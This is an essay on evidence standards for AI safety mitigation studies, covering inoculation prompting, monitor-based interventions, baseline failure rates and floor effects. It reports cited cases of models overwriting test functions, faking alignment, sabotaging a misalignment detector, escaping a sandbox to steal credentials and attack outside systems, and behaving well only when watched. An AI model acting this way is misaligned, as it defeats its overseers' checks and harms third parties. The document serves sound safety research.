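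Newer methods have the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the risky training data with an invented "quarantine" token. Prompts that said something similar without using the token, such as that the assistant was in quarantine mode, still increased misalignment. The same prompts had made no difference before the risky finetuning, so their wording alone did not explain the bad behaviour.

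Researchers can look for hidden failures with prompts that resemble the training data. They should give the same prompts to models that never had the harmful training, because misbehaviour that a prompt causes in any model is not evidence of a hidden failure. The model's internal states can help researchers choose the prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

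Such mitigations can still be useful. *Conditional misalignment* found that they often lowered the rate of bad behaviour even when the prompt contained a trigger. But if the failure still occurs on some prompts, researchers can claim only that the mitigation made it rarer or confined it to those prompts.

Researchers have to test again later to find failures that a mitigation only postponed. In medicine, they can use a randomised withdrawal trial, in which every patient takes the drug and a randomly chosen group then switches to placebo. A comparable AI study would continue training treated and untreated models without the mitigation, on tasks where hacking is rewarded, and test whether the treated models come to hack as often as the untreated ones.

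Even if a mitigation permanently removes one failure, another may replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studied models that agree with users' false claims on greatest common divisor problems. Inoculation rarely led the models to reject the false claim and give the right answer. A study that counted only agreement could report success even though the user still didn't get a correct answer.

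### Four kinds of claim

Researchers make several claims about mitigations and models that sound alike but need different evidence.

| Claim | Favourable result | Could an insensitive study produce it? | What else researchers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mitigation reduces the failure | Untreated models fail and treated ones do not | Only by chance | Arms that are otherwise alike, and tests for hidden failures |
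| It works as well as an existing mitigation | Failure rates are similar under both | Yes | An untreated arm that fails, or strong evidence that it would have |
| It does no harm | Models behave alike with and without it | Yes | A change known to cause the harm, which the same tests detect |
| This model is safe | The model rarely or never fails | Yes | Models known to fail, which the same tests detect, and tests that cover real use |

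A claim that a mitigation reduces a failure needs no separate evidence of assay sensitivity when untreated models fail and treated ones do not. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent. The higher rates show that the evaluation could detect emergent misalignment in these models.

The same experiments support a claim of equivalence. Two of the three starting models had gone through alignment pretraining, in which developers select the original training text to give a model good values, and the third had not. Inoculation had the same effect on both kinds of model to within 3 percentage points. The effects could also have matched because inoculation did nothing to any of the models, but the large drops rule this out. The 3-point margin is wide, at almost half of the whole effect. With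 strong inoculation, however, the confidence intervals put every treated rate below 0.7 percent, so those rates could differ only slightly.

Potraghloo and colleagues ran something close to a three-arm medical trial. On 889 new requests, they compared the original models, the same models using fewer experts, and the models using fewer experts with the remedy added. Using fewer experts raised harmful compliance by 5.8 to 21.4 points. With the remedy, the rise was 0.6 to 2.6 points, and two of the three models met the researchers' standard for being no worse than the original. Because the models got clearly worse on the same requests without the remedy, the small rise with it is good evidence that the remedy worked.

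The FDA's E10 guidance says that a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include another treatment that does. A study by Gringras made a similar comparison between scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools or dividing up its work. Two scaffolds each lowered average scores on four safety benchmarks by 0.8 points, within a margin of 2 points set in advance. A third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered the average by 7.3 points, so the benchmarks could detect some kinds of harm. But this scaffold also dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Detecting that problem is weak evidence that the benchmarks would detect the harm from a scaffold that made models more deceptive.

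An average can also hide harm to individual models. On one benchmark, the scaffold that splits up questions made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8 points. The average change across those two models is a decrease of about one point.

Researchers can claim that a model is safe without showing that it would have failed without a mitigation, since a model that was never going to sabotage anything is also safe. They do need an evaluation that would have caught the failure across the full range of situations where people will use the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that many benchmarks cannot support such a claim. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have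 to piece those facts together from emails, chats and files, and it could actually make the copy. They concede that their evidence is preliminary, but the burden of proof lies with anyone who infers safety from the questionnaire.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticised researchers who conclude that two treatments do not differ because a study found no significant difference between them. One trial they discussed compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection procedure, for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

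The trial had only a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference the researchers were looking for, if that difference existed. At the usual significance threshold, a trial also has a 5 percent chance of a significant result when the treatments are identical. The result was therefore about equally likely whether or not the difference existed, and it provided almost no evidence on the question.

Absence is evidence when the study would probably have found the thing if it were there. Let *s* be the probability that a study records at least one failure if the model is prone to it, and suppose the study never raises a false alarm. Then a clean result changes the odds that the model is prone to the failure as follows:

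odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *s*).

If the odds were even beforehand and *s* is 0.95, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is prone to the failure from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If *s* is 0.05, it lowers the probability only to about 49 percent, which is still evidence that the model is not prone to the failure, but far too weak to act on.

*Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd stop)* (2018), an excerpt from a book by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, gives an everyday example. After a stay in Britain, Mayo finds that three scales all show a gain of four or five pounds. The scales also register the extra three pounds when Mayo holds three one-pound books, which serve as a positive control, so the scales can evidently detect a change of that size. If the same scales had shown no gain, that would have been good evidence that there was none.

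Very large studies need a different precaution, because with enough data even a trivial effect is statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials to test what language models can report about their own computation. It therefore calculated the tightest bound its data could place on the effect. Mitigation researchers could do the same and report, for example, that any increase in sabotage was below 0.4 points. But this bounds only what the evaluation measures, so a test that cannot detect sabotage will give a very tight bound around zero.

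### How assay sensitivity differs from related ideas

Researchers calculate statistical power for an effect of an assumed size. Suppose they expect a mitigation to cut the share of training runs that produce a reward-hacking model from 30 to 10 percent. With 100 models in each arm, the study has about 95 percent power to detect that drop. If no untreated model hacks, the study has no assay sensitivity, even though the calculation was correct, because the reward hacking it assumed did not occur.

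In diagnostics, sensitivity means the share of true cases that a test flags. A judge that catches 99 of every 100 sabotage attempts is very sensitive, but a study that uses it can't show that a mitigation prevents sabotage if no model in either arm attempts it. A mediocre judge can be good enough when the failure is common. If untreated models sabotage 30 percent of tasks and the judge catches half of the attempts, the study still records a rate of 15 percent, which is high enough for an improvement to be visible.

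An evaluation has construct validity if it measures what researchers say it measures. Gringras first registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, but later realised that they did not measure a safety property and replaced them. An evaluation without construct validity cannot be relied on to detect the failure a mitigation is meant to prevent. Validity is not enough, however, because the failure must also occur without the mitigation. Researchers could validly test self-copying by giving agents real access to a company's files and recording whether they copy themselves, but if untreated agents never do, the test cannot show whether a mitigation prevents it.

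Researchers use a manipulation check to confirm that a treatment did what they intended. Before training, Riché and Warncke measured how strongly each of their prompts brought out each trait, and confirmed that the irrelevant prompts did not bring out the traits. This was a useful check on the treatments, but it could not have shown whether the models would become misaligned without inoculation.

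Assay sensitivity is most closely related to severe testing, a theory of evidence that Mayo developed. Mayo and Spanos (2006) say in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* that a claim passes a severe test if the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

In their example, researchers want to know whether an average exceeds 12. They take 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2, so the sample average has a standard error of 0.2, and they will report an excess only if the sample average is above about 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, and a character called Ms Rosy concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were 12.1, the sample average would exceed 12.3 only 16 percent of the time, so her claim has a severity of just 0.16 and the data hardly test it. The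 claim that the true average is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997 on the same data.

Severity is judged for a particular claim and result, whereas assay sensitivity is a property of the study. Suppose a treated model passes 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 20,000. Assuming the evaluation can detect the failure, the claim that the rate is below 1 percent has therefore passed a severe test. If the untreated model also passes all 1,000 tests, the study still lacks assay sensitivity for the mitigation.

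A clean result from an insensitive evaluation is poor evidence that a model is harmless, because the result is about as probable for a dangerous model. This is true whether or not severity should count once the data are in. Critics of severe testing say it should not. They appeal to the Likelihood Principle, which holds that evidence depends only on how probable the actual data are under each hypothesis, not on what other results the test might have given. Mayo (2025) defends severity against them and agrees that much of the dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians is over this question.

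### Where the medical analogy strains

Researchers can copy a model and test it with and without a modification, whereas a patient in a crossover trial takes the drug and the placebo in turn and changes in between. Potraghloo and colleagues gave the same prompts to the original and modified versions of each model and counted the prompts where the answer changed from safe to harmful or back. They also reran the original models with the prompts in a different order to measure how much the results varied when the model stayed the same. Across 84 such comparisons, the net change never exceeded 2.75 points, so a difference of 18 points is very unlikely to be noise from rerunning the model.

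An untreated arm is also easier to justify than a placebo arm in a clinical trial, because a lab can usually train an untreated model without hurting anyone, provided it contains the model properly. Cost is a better reason than the risk of harm for omitting the arm, since a lab may be able to afford only one full-scale training run.

Copies of a single model are less useful when the mitigation is part of training. In the Hitler experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the inoculated models, while others called themselves Hitler up to 90 percent of the time. These models differed only in their random seed, so copies of any one of them would not have shown the training recipe's usual effect.

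The analogy with clinical trials also assumes that the disease exists. Patients enter a depression trial because they are depressed, and past trials indicate how they tend to fare on placebo. Some of the AI failures that most worry researchers, such as a model patiently working to escape human control, may never have occurred in the kind of model under study. Researchers then have no record from which to set a margin. They can build a model organism, a model deliberately made to show the failure, but they must then argue that a mitigation that works on it would also work on a model that developed the failure without being made to. Even good records go out of date quickly, because AI developers may replace a model within months.

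Finally, a model that recognises an evaluation may be able to withhold the behaviour being tested, whereas a patient who guesses which treatment they are getting cannot choose to shrink a tumour. If models in both arms do this, neither arm shows the failure, and researchers can at least see that they have nothing to compare. A mitigation that makes models better at recognising tests is more dangerous. Untreated models would then fail and treated ones would pass, as if the mitigation had worked, even though both might behave equally badly in real use.

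## How often the failure appears without the mitigation

The baseline emergence rate is how often a failure appears in untreated models. It can be measured across training runs, as the share of untreated runs that produce a model with the failure, or across responses, as the share of one untreated model's answers that show the failure.

The two rates can be very different. Suppose half of the untreated runs produce models that hack in 80 percent of responses, and the other half produce models that never hack. The average across all responses is 40 percent, but no model hacks at that rate. If researchers train one untreated model and one treated model, a useless mitigation has a one in four chance of appearing to cut hacking from 80 percent to zero.

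### Why thousands of responses are still one run

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports the share of misaligned responses from three models, finetuned on medical, financial and sports data to make them misaligned. Each model answered 168 prompts eight times, for a total of 1,344 responses per model, and the misaligned shares were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent. If the responses are independent, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. That margin applies only to these three models and doesn't include how much the rates might change if the same finetuning were repeated with a new seed.

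Responses from one model resemble each other because they share everything that happened during its training. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if responses from the same run are no more alike than responses from different runs, and 1 if all responses from a run are the same. With *k* runs and *m* responses from each, the data are worth about

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

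independent responses. With five runs, 1,000 responses from each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 5,000 responses are worth about ten. A million responses from each run would still be worth about ten, whereas ten more runs would raise the figure to about 30.

When a mitigation acts on a finished model, responses are the right unit to count. In an informal experiment on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in all ten attempts at a task. After the experimenter added the line "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", o3 cheated in three of ten. Ten attempts per condition are enough to show that the line affected o3 on that task.

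### How many clean runs rule out a useless mitigation

Suppose each untreated run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the mitigation does nothing. Then all *n* treated runs will be free of the failure with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an untreated model shows the failure with probability *p* = 0.3, and researchers train four models with a mitigation that has no effect, the probability that none of the four shows the failure is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. To get that probability below 0.05, researchers need to train nine models. If *p* is 0.05, they need 59.

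| Share of untreated runs that fail | Chance of four clean runs with a useless mitigation | Runs needed to bring the chance of an all-clean result below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 2 |
| 60% | 2.6% | 4 |
| 30% | 24% | 9 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 5% | 81% | 59 |

Few researchers have the compute for 59 treated runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems. Its runs with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged about 49 GPU-hours each. At that rate, 59 treated runs would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, and frontier models would need more because they are far larger.

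The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a series of clean runs. The 95 percent bound is the failure rate *u* at which *n* clean runs in a row would have a 5 percent chance of occurring, so (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, *u* is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After a hundred clean runs, the bound is about 3 percent. This approximation overstates the bound when *n* is small, but the exact bound is still 26 percent after ten clean runs and 53 percent after four, so a treated recipe with four clean runs could still fail more than half the time.

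### When the baseline is only an estimate

So far *p* has been a known number, but researchers usually have to estimate it from a few untreated runs. Suppose three of five untreated runs fail and none of five treated runs do. If *p* were 60 percent, a useless mitigation would give five clean runs only 1 percent of the time. But three failures in five runs are compatible with any rate from about 15 to 95 percent. At 15 percent, a useless mitigation would give five clean runs 44 percent of the time.

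Fisher's exact test doesn't require guessing *p*. It treats the total of three failures in ten runs as fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would put all three in the untreated arm. There are 120 ways to choose which three runs fail, and in 10 of them all three are untreated, so the probability is 1/12, or about 0.083. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles it to 0.17, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Four failures out of five against zero out of five would give 0.048, and five against zero would give 0.008.

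A Bayesian can average over the possible values of *p*. If a researcher initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and then sees three failures in five untreated runs, the probability that five more untreated runs would all be clean is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. If the researcher also began with even odds that the mitigation was useless or perfect, five clean treated runs would lower the probability that it is useless from 50 percent to about 4 percent.

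Now suppose that none of the five untreated runs had failed. The probability that five more would be clean is then 6/11, so five clean treated runs lower the probability that the mitigation is useless only from 50 to 35 percent. Even that small drop comes from the starting assumption that high failure rates were as likely as low ones, and it would shrink towards zero with more clean untreated runs.

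The Bayesian result for three failures in five looks better than Fisher's partly because it assumes a mitigation is either useless or perfect. A mitigation that cut the failure rate from 60 to 30 percent would also give five clean runs about 17 percent of the time. Researchers need more runs to measure how well a mitigation works than to detect whether it does anything.

### A setting where every untreated run hacks

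A study can use fewer runs if nearly every untreated run fails. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built such a setting without instructing the model to hack. They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for coding practice. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. If the model wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests.

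Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of responses. In every run without a mitigation, hacking took hold after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. A run counted as hacked once hacks outnumbered correct solutions in a training step. On test problems, the models from these runs hacked in 79 percent of responses, and in another 14 percent they solved the problem but still wrote their own evaluation function. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked in about 0 percent of responses, so ordinary training on these problems did not produce the behaviour.

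The researchers then tried several mitigations, with three seeds for each. Most used a monitor to detect hacks during training and either penalised the flagged responses or screened them out so that the model did not learn from them. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9 percent. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied widely between runs.

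Most of the monitored runs either avoided hacking entirely or ended with hacking in 40 to 60 percent of responses, so averages can mislead. When the researchers added random errors to the perfect monitor, reducing its accuracy to 90 percent, penalties left an average hacking rate of 15 percent, with one of the three runs hacked. A probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80 percent accurate during training, but none of its three penalty runs became hacked. The researchers suggested that the probe might be detecting precursors of hacking. But with only three runs each, a difference of one hacked run is no real evidence that the probe did better.

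For its significance test, *Steering RL Training* averaged each test problem's scores over the three seeds and ten samples, then compared conditions across the 113 problems. With that many problems, the test could give very small p-values without showing whether a fourth seed would give a similar result. The paper warns that looking at a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion.

The same researchers later used ten seeds per condition in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), and all ten untreated runs hacked on the standard problems. By the same reasoning that gives an upper bound after clean runs, this puts the baseline hacking rate above about 74 percent. Even at 74 percent, three runs with a useless mitigation would all be clean less than 2 percent of the time. Three seeds were therefore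 enough to show that a mitigation with three clean runs had an effect.

Screening with a perfect monitor looked successful on three seeds in 2025, but hacking occurred in four of ten runs in the later study. Three seeds were too few to show that screening was reliable, because a method that fails 40 percent of the time will still give three clean runs about 22 percent of the time. The later runs were also twice as long, so some of the hacking may have started after the 2025 runs would have ended.

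Wong and colleagues explain why hacking occurred despite a perfect monitor. Screening removed successful hacks but left in failed attempts and correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, so the model could still learn to overwrite tests.

A high baseline on one task does not guarantee a high baseline on another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tested a method that penalises the model during training if its word-by-word predictions on the prompt drift from those of the original model. Hacking stayed below 3 percent on three tasks, while standard training produced rates of up to 100 percent. That figure is only the highest rate, and the value of each result depends on the baseline for that task.

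### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when the failure rate is so low in every arm that the study cannot detect a reduction from any mitigation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 40 to 20 percent, researchers need about 80 independent runs or responses in each arm. To detect a drop from 2 to 1 percent, they need about 2,300 in each arm, even though both drops halve the failure rate.

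An informal experiment from June 2026 had this problem. It adapted the reward-hacking experiment of Golechha and colleagues to test whether a model can learn to hack even from documents labeled as false. The researcher trained one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on documents about reward hacks and another on the same documents with warnings that their contents were false, and gave a third version no documents. Each version then went through two reinforcement learning runs on 93 flawed coding problems.

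Neither of the two runs without documents learned to hack. They spent most of their training learning the required format and how to keep their reasoning short. Both groups with documents hacked more, though the amount varied between runs, and they mostly hardcoded the expected answers instead of using the hacks in the documents. Seeing no hacking in two runs is compatible with as many as 78 percent of such runs learning to hack, so this result does not show that models without the documents would rarely hack. These two runs also could not have served as the untreated arm for testing a mitigation, because they had no hacking to remove.

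Differences between seeds also obscured the effect of the warnings. The researcher measured misalignment before reinforcement learning, and the original model scored 0.023. With one seed, the model trained on the documents with warnings scored 0.147 and the one trained without warnings scored 0.062. With another seed, the scores were 0.073 with warnings and 0.142 without, so either seed alone would have suggested a clear effect, but in opposite directions.

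More effort does not always raise a low baseline. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. They trained Qwen 3 models with many variations of the method, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. Some of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy solutions that passed weak tests. These false positives inflate the measured baseline, and a mitigation against hacking would not remove them.

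Qwen 3 models hacked readily in *Steering RL Training*, so the low rate at EleutherAI was not a fixed property of the model family. A model's earlier training can also affect the rate. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a more advanced model wrote training examples for a weaker one, and 1.2 percent of them contained unrequested hacks. Those examples were enough to cause heavy hacking when the weaker model later went through reinforcement learning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples appeared to eliminate it almost at once.

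Stopping training too early can also create a floor effect. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's responses are hacks. Onset varied so much between repeated runs that the median of five runs differed from the median of another five, trained in the same way, by 24 percent on average. A model that hacked more before training could take longer to reach onset than one that hacked less, so researchers cannot infer the baseline from the starting model alone.

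When hacking starts also depends on ordinary training choices. Generating more responses per problem could make it start earlier. Deng and colleagues changed the order of the problems and delayed hacking by 97 percent on average compared with four simpler orderings. If only the treated arm used an ordering that delays hacking, a useless mitigation could seem to prevent it.

### When one failure depends on another

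If misalignment arises only in runs where the model first learns to hack, the baseline for misalignment is

P(misaligned) = P(hacks) × P(misaligned, given that it hacks).

Suppose 60 percent of untreated runs learn to hack and half of those become misaligned. The baseline misalignment rate is then 30 percent, and researchers need nine treated runs with no detected misalignment to rule out a useless mitigation at the 5 percent level. If 30 percent of untreated runs learn to hack and 30 percent of those become misaligned, the baseline is 9 percent and they need 32 such runs. If the evaluation also misses half of the misaligned models, they need 66.

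The formula needs another term if models can become misaligned without hacking. In the June 2026 experiment, training on documents about hacks raised misalignment scores before reinforcement learning began. A mitigation that acts only on reinforcement learning cannot prevent that increase.

Researchers can drop the first factor by analysing only the runs that hacked. This can be reasonable for inoculation prompting, which does not try to stop hacking during training. One inoculated run in *Steering RL Training* never learned to hack, so it could not test whether the method worked. The same selection would be misleading for a mitigation that prevents hacking, because it would keep only the treated runs where the mitigation had failed. Those runs may also differ from the average untreated run in other ways.

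### When a low baseline makes intervening harmful

A mitigation with side effects may do more harm than good if the failure is rare. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) works out how often an agent must fail at its tasks for intervention to help more than it harms. In the experiments, a small language model called a critic monitors the agent. When the critic predicts failure, it either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning. "Failure" here means not completing the task, rather than misalignment.

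Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic. Let *r* be the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and *d* the share of the agent's successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed about 89 percent of the time. The critic turned about 12 percent of the failures into successes and about 56 percent of the successes into failures. At those rates, the critic should help only if the agent fails more than 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82 percent, of the time. The pilot's failure rate was above that threshold, for a predicted gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best of four versions of the intervention raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

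The pilot's gain could not test the formula, because the formula only adds up rescued and spoiled tasks. The full set was a better test, although the estimate of *d* was uncertain because the agent succeeded at only about five of the 50 pilot tasks without help.

On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the agents failed only 30 to 43 percent of the time without the critic, and none did better with it. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64 percent to about 38 percent at best. On held-out tasks, the critic rated a case that would fail as riskier than one that would succeed about 94 percent of the time. It still did harm because interrupting an agent that would have succeeded often made it abandon a correct answer.

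The formula gives one rescued task the same weight as one spoiled task, which is reasonable for household chores but not for sabotage. If preventing one failure is worth *w* ordinary successes, the threshold becomes *d* / (*wr* + *d*). With the pilot's values of *r* and *d* and a *w* of 100, it falls from 82 percent to about 4.5 percent. A lab might accept a substantial loss of ordinary performance to guard against a rare disaster, but it still needs a rough estimate of the baseline failure rate to justify that loss. In *Steering RL Training*, inaccurate monitors made models worse at coding, and a monitor has no benefit to offset that loss if the model would never have hacked without it.

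### Does tuning a setting until it fails make it unrepresentative?

Researchers often get a high baseline by adjusting the setting until untreated models fail. *Steering RL Training* used medium and hard problems and removed those that the model already solved every time. According to a footnote, the problems had to be hard enough to induce hacking within a reasonable number of steps. In the follow-up study, Wong and colleagues replaced the standard problems, which the model solved 20 percent of the time before training, with easier ones that it solved 49 percent of the time. Only six of ten untreated runs then hacked, and doubling the length of training made little difference.

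A setting chosen because models fail in it may be unlike the settings where developers use the mitigation. That is a good reason not to treat its baseline as an estimate of how often real models hack, but a weaker reason to reject the comparison between arms. Medical researchers test drugs for preventing heart attacks on people at high risk of having one. They learn whether the drug works in such people without claiming that everyone's risk is that high.

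A mitigation may work only because it counteracts the conditions that made the failure common. For example, adding easier problems reduces hacking in a setting that researchers built from hard ones, but this partly reverses their own choice and might do little where models hack for another reason. Conversely, a setting that pushes every run into hacking might overwhelm a mitigation that would have been adequate under milder pressure.

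How researchers raise the baseline therefore matters. EleutherAI could get its Qwen models to hack by prompting them to look for hacks, but considered this too unlike plausible training and switched to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. After finetuning on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used new types of exploit in about 25 percent of cases without being asked, compared with less than 5 percent for Qwen 3 32B. Choosing a more susceptible model is also a form of selection, but it keeps the task closer to ordinary coding. The contaminated examples in *Countdown-Code* are even more natural, because nobody added them on purpose.

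Tuning can also exaggerate the baseline failure rate by chance. Suppose researchers try 20 settings, with three untreated runs in each, and the true failure rate is 30 percent in all of them. The chance that all three runs fail in at least one setting is 42 percent. If the researchers pick that setting and train three treated models, a useless mitigation will give three clean runs about a third of the time. In those cases, they will report three failures out of three without the mitigation and none out of three with it.

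To avoid this, researchers can fix the setting, then train new untreated models alongside the treated ones and exclude the tuning runs from the comparison. They can also report the settings they discarded and test the mitigation in several settings with different baselines. If it works on both hard and easy problems, for example, its success is less likely to depend on how the researchers chose the problems.

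## Inoculation prompting tested with strong and weak baseline failure

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop hacking from spreading into broader misalignment, so researchers can see it work only where hacking would otherwise spread. Three groups have tested it with reinforcement learning on coding problems that a model can cheat on. Two found that it works and one found no clear benefit. Their untreated models also showed very different amounts of misalignment, which could explain the disagreement even if inoculation works equally well in all three setups.

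### Anthropic's production coding tasks

The earliest of the three experiments is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in programming environments from Anthropic's production training.

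The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it should not mention wanting to hack Anthropic's servers and made up a more pleasant answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

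The researchers then varied what the training prompt said about hacking. Strict warnings against it led to the most misalignment and encouragement to the least, although the inoculated models still hacked. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the mitigations that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

This experiment could detect a benefit from inoculation because the failure was common without it and took several forms that the tests picked up. If adding any sentence during training and removing it afterwards were enough to lower misalignment (conditionalization), the warnings should have lowered it too. They raised it instead, so the meaning of the prompt probably mattered, even if conditionalization accounts for part of the benefit.

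The choice of tests also mattered. Ordinary safety training, in which people or models rate the answers, made the hacking model look aligned in chat but left it misaligned on programming tasks. A study with only chat questions would have made that training look successful.

A later Anthropic experiment produced a more severe failure that is even easier to miss. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. But the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy. Testing inoculation on such a model with ordinary alignment questions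 would therefore produce a floor effect, because the questions would detect no misalignment for inoculation to reduce.

The comparison with the starting checkpoint shows that something in the training caused the attacks, but it doesn't separate the effect of the hacking from that of the rest of a very large amount of reinforcement learning. To do that, researchers would have to train the same checkpoint on the same environments with the loopholes closed. Qi and colleagues appropriately call reward hacking only a plausible risk factor.

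### The same experiment with open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's weights or Anthropic's training methods, so they cannot tell whether the result depends on something specific to either. Golechha and colleagues therefore rebuilt the experiment with open tools and four open models: Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion.

The competitive programming problems were so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them, so hacking was the easiest way to get a reward. The environment allowed three hacks. A model could exit before the tests ran, submit an object that evaluates as equal to anything, or add a file that changes the test report to "passed".

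In the prompted setting, the system prompt described these hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway under most training configurations. In the other setting, the models learned about the hacks only from synthetic documents. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either of its two seeds, so an inoculation prompt had no hacking to act on in those four runs.

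Getting the hacking was the easier part. The models that hacked mostly showed little broader misalignment. The researchers list the four most misaligned models from the prompted setting:

| Model | KL penalty | Overall score | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
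| Olmo 32B | 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |

(The KL penalty discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour during training.) On two other sets of questions, none of these models gave misaligned answers more than 3.5 percent of the time.

The overall scores look slightly too low. Golechha and colleagues started with Anthropic's six evaluations and dropped two that did not suit open models, but each overall score equals the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six. Dividing by four gives 6.0 to 9.6 percent, which is still low. Dividing by six does not affect comparisons between models, but it means that an inoculation prompt that eliminated an 18 percent rate of framing colleagues would lower the reported score by only three points.

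Training on documents gave higher scores for the smaller model, Olmo 7B, at 12.8 percent with one seed and 10.0 percent with the other. Most of this came from framing colleagues, which the model did in 65 and 39 percent of tests. However, a trial of inoculation needs a large rise caused by hacking, rather than just a high score, and Olmo 7B also drifted somewhat towards misalignment when the researchers trained it with the hacks disabled. The rise was clearer for Olmo 32B, although its scores were only about 6 percent.

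The researchers also ran a check that involved no reward hacking. They finetuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the best-known cause of emergent misalignment, and its overall score rose by about 4 percentage points. They offer this as a baseline and say they don't know whether it is an upper bound. It can't be a strict one, since one Olmo 32B run in a sweep of training settings scored 8.6 percent. It is still informative as a rough ceiling, because if insecure code moves the score by four points, a mitigation has about four points to remove. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 independent responses in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 4 to 2 percent, even ignoring variation between training runs.

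### Six prompts with one run each

Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation on Olmo 7B in the prompted setting, with a KL penalty of 0.02. They trained the model six times, changing the end of the system prompt each time. Two endings allowed or requested hacking, one forbade it, one called it misaligned, and one was neutral. The sixth run had no added text.

The prompts are well chosen because the neutral ending serves as a placebo and the two disapproving ones allow the same comparison that was striking at Anthropic. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when the prompt asked it to. But unlike at Anthropic, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest misalignment rates on both staged tests, which measured whether a model would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. A reader pointed out that the request to hack had produced the highest average, and asked how much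 to read into this given the low rates and wide error bars. The researchers agreed that the experiment provided little evidence about inoculation.

They were right to agree, because if all six prompts were equivalent, one of the two permissive ones would still rank worst a third of the time.

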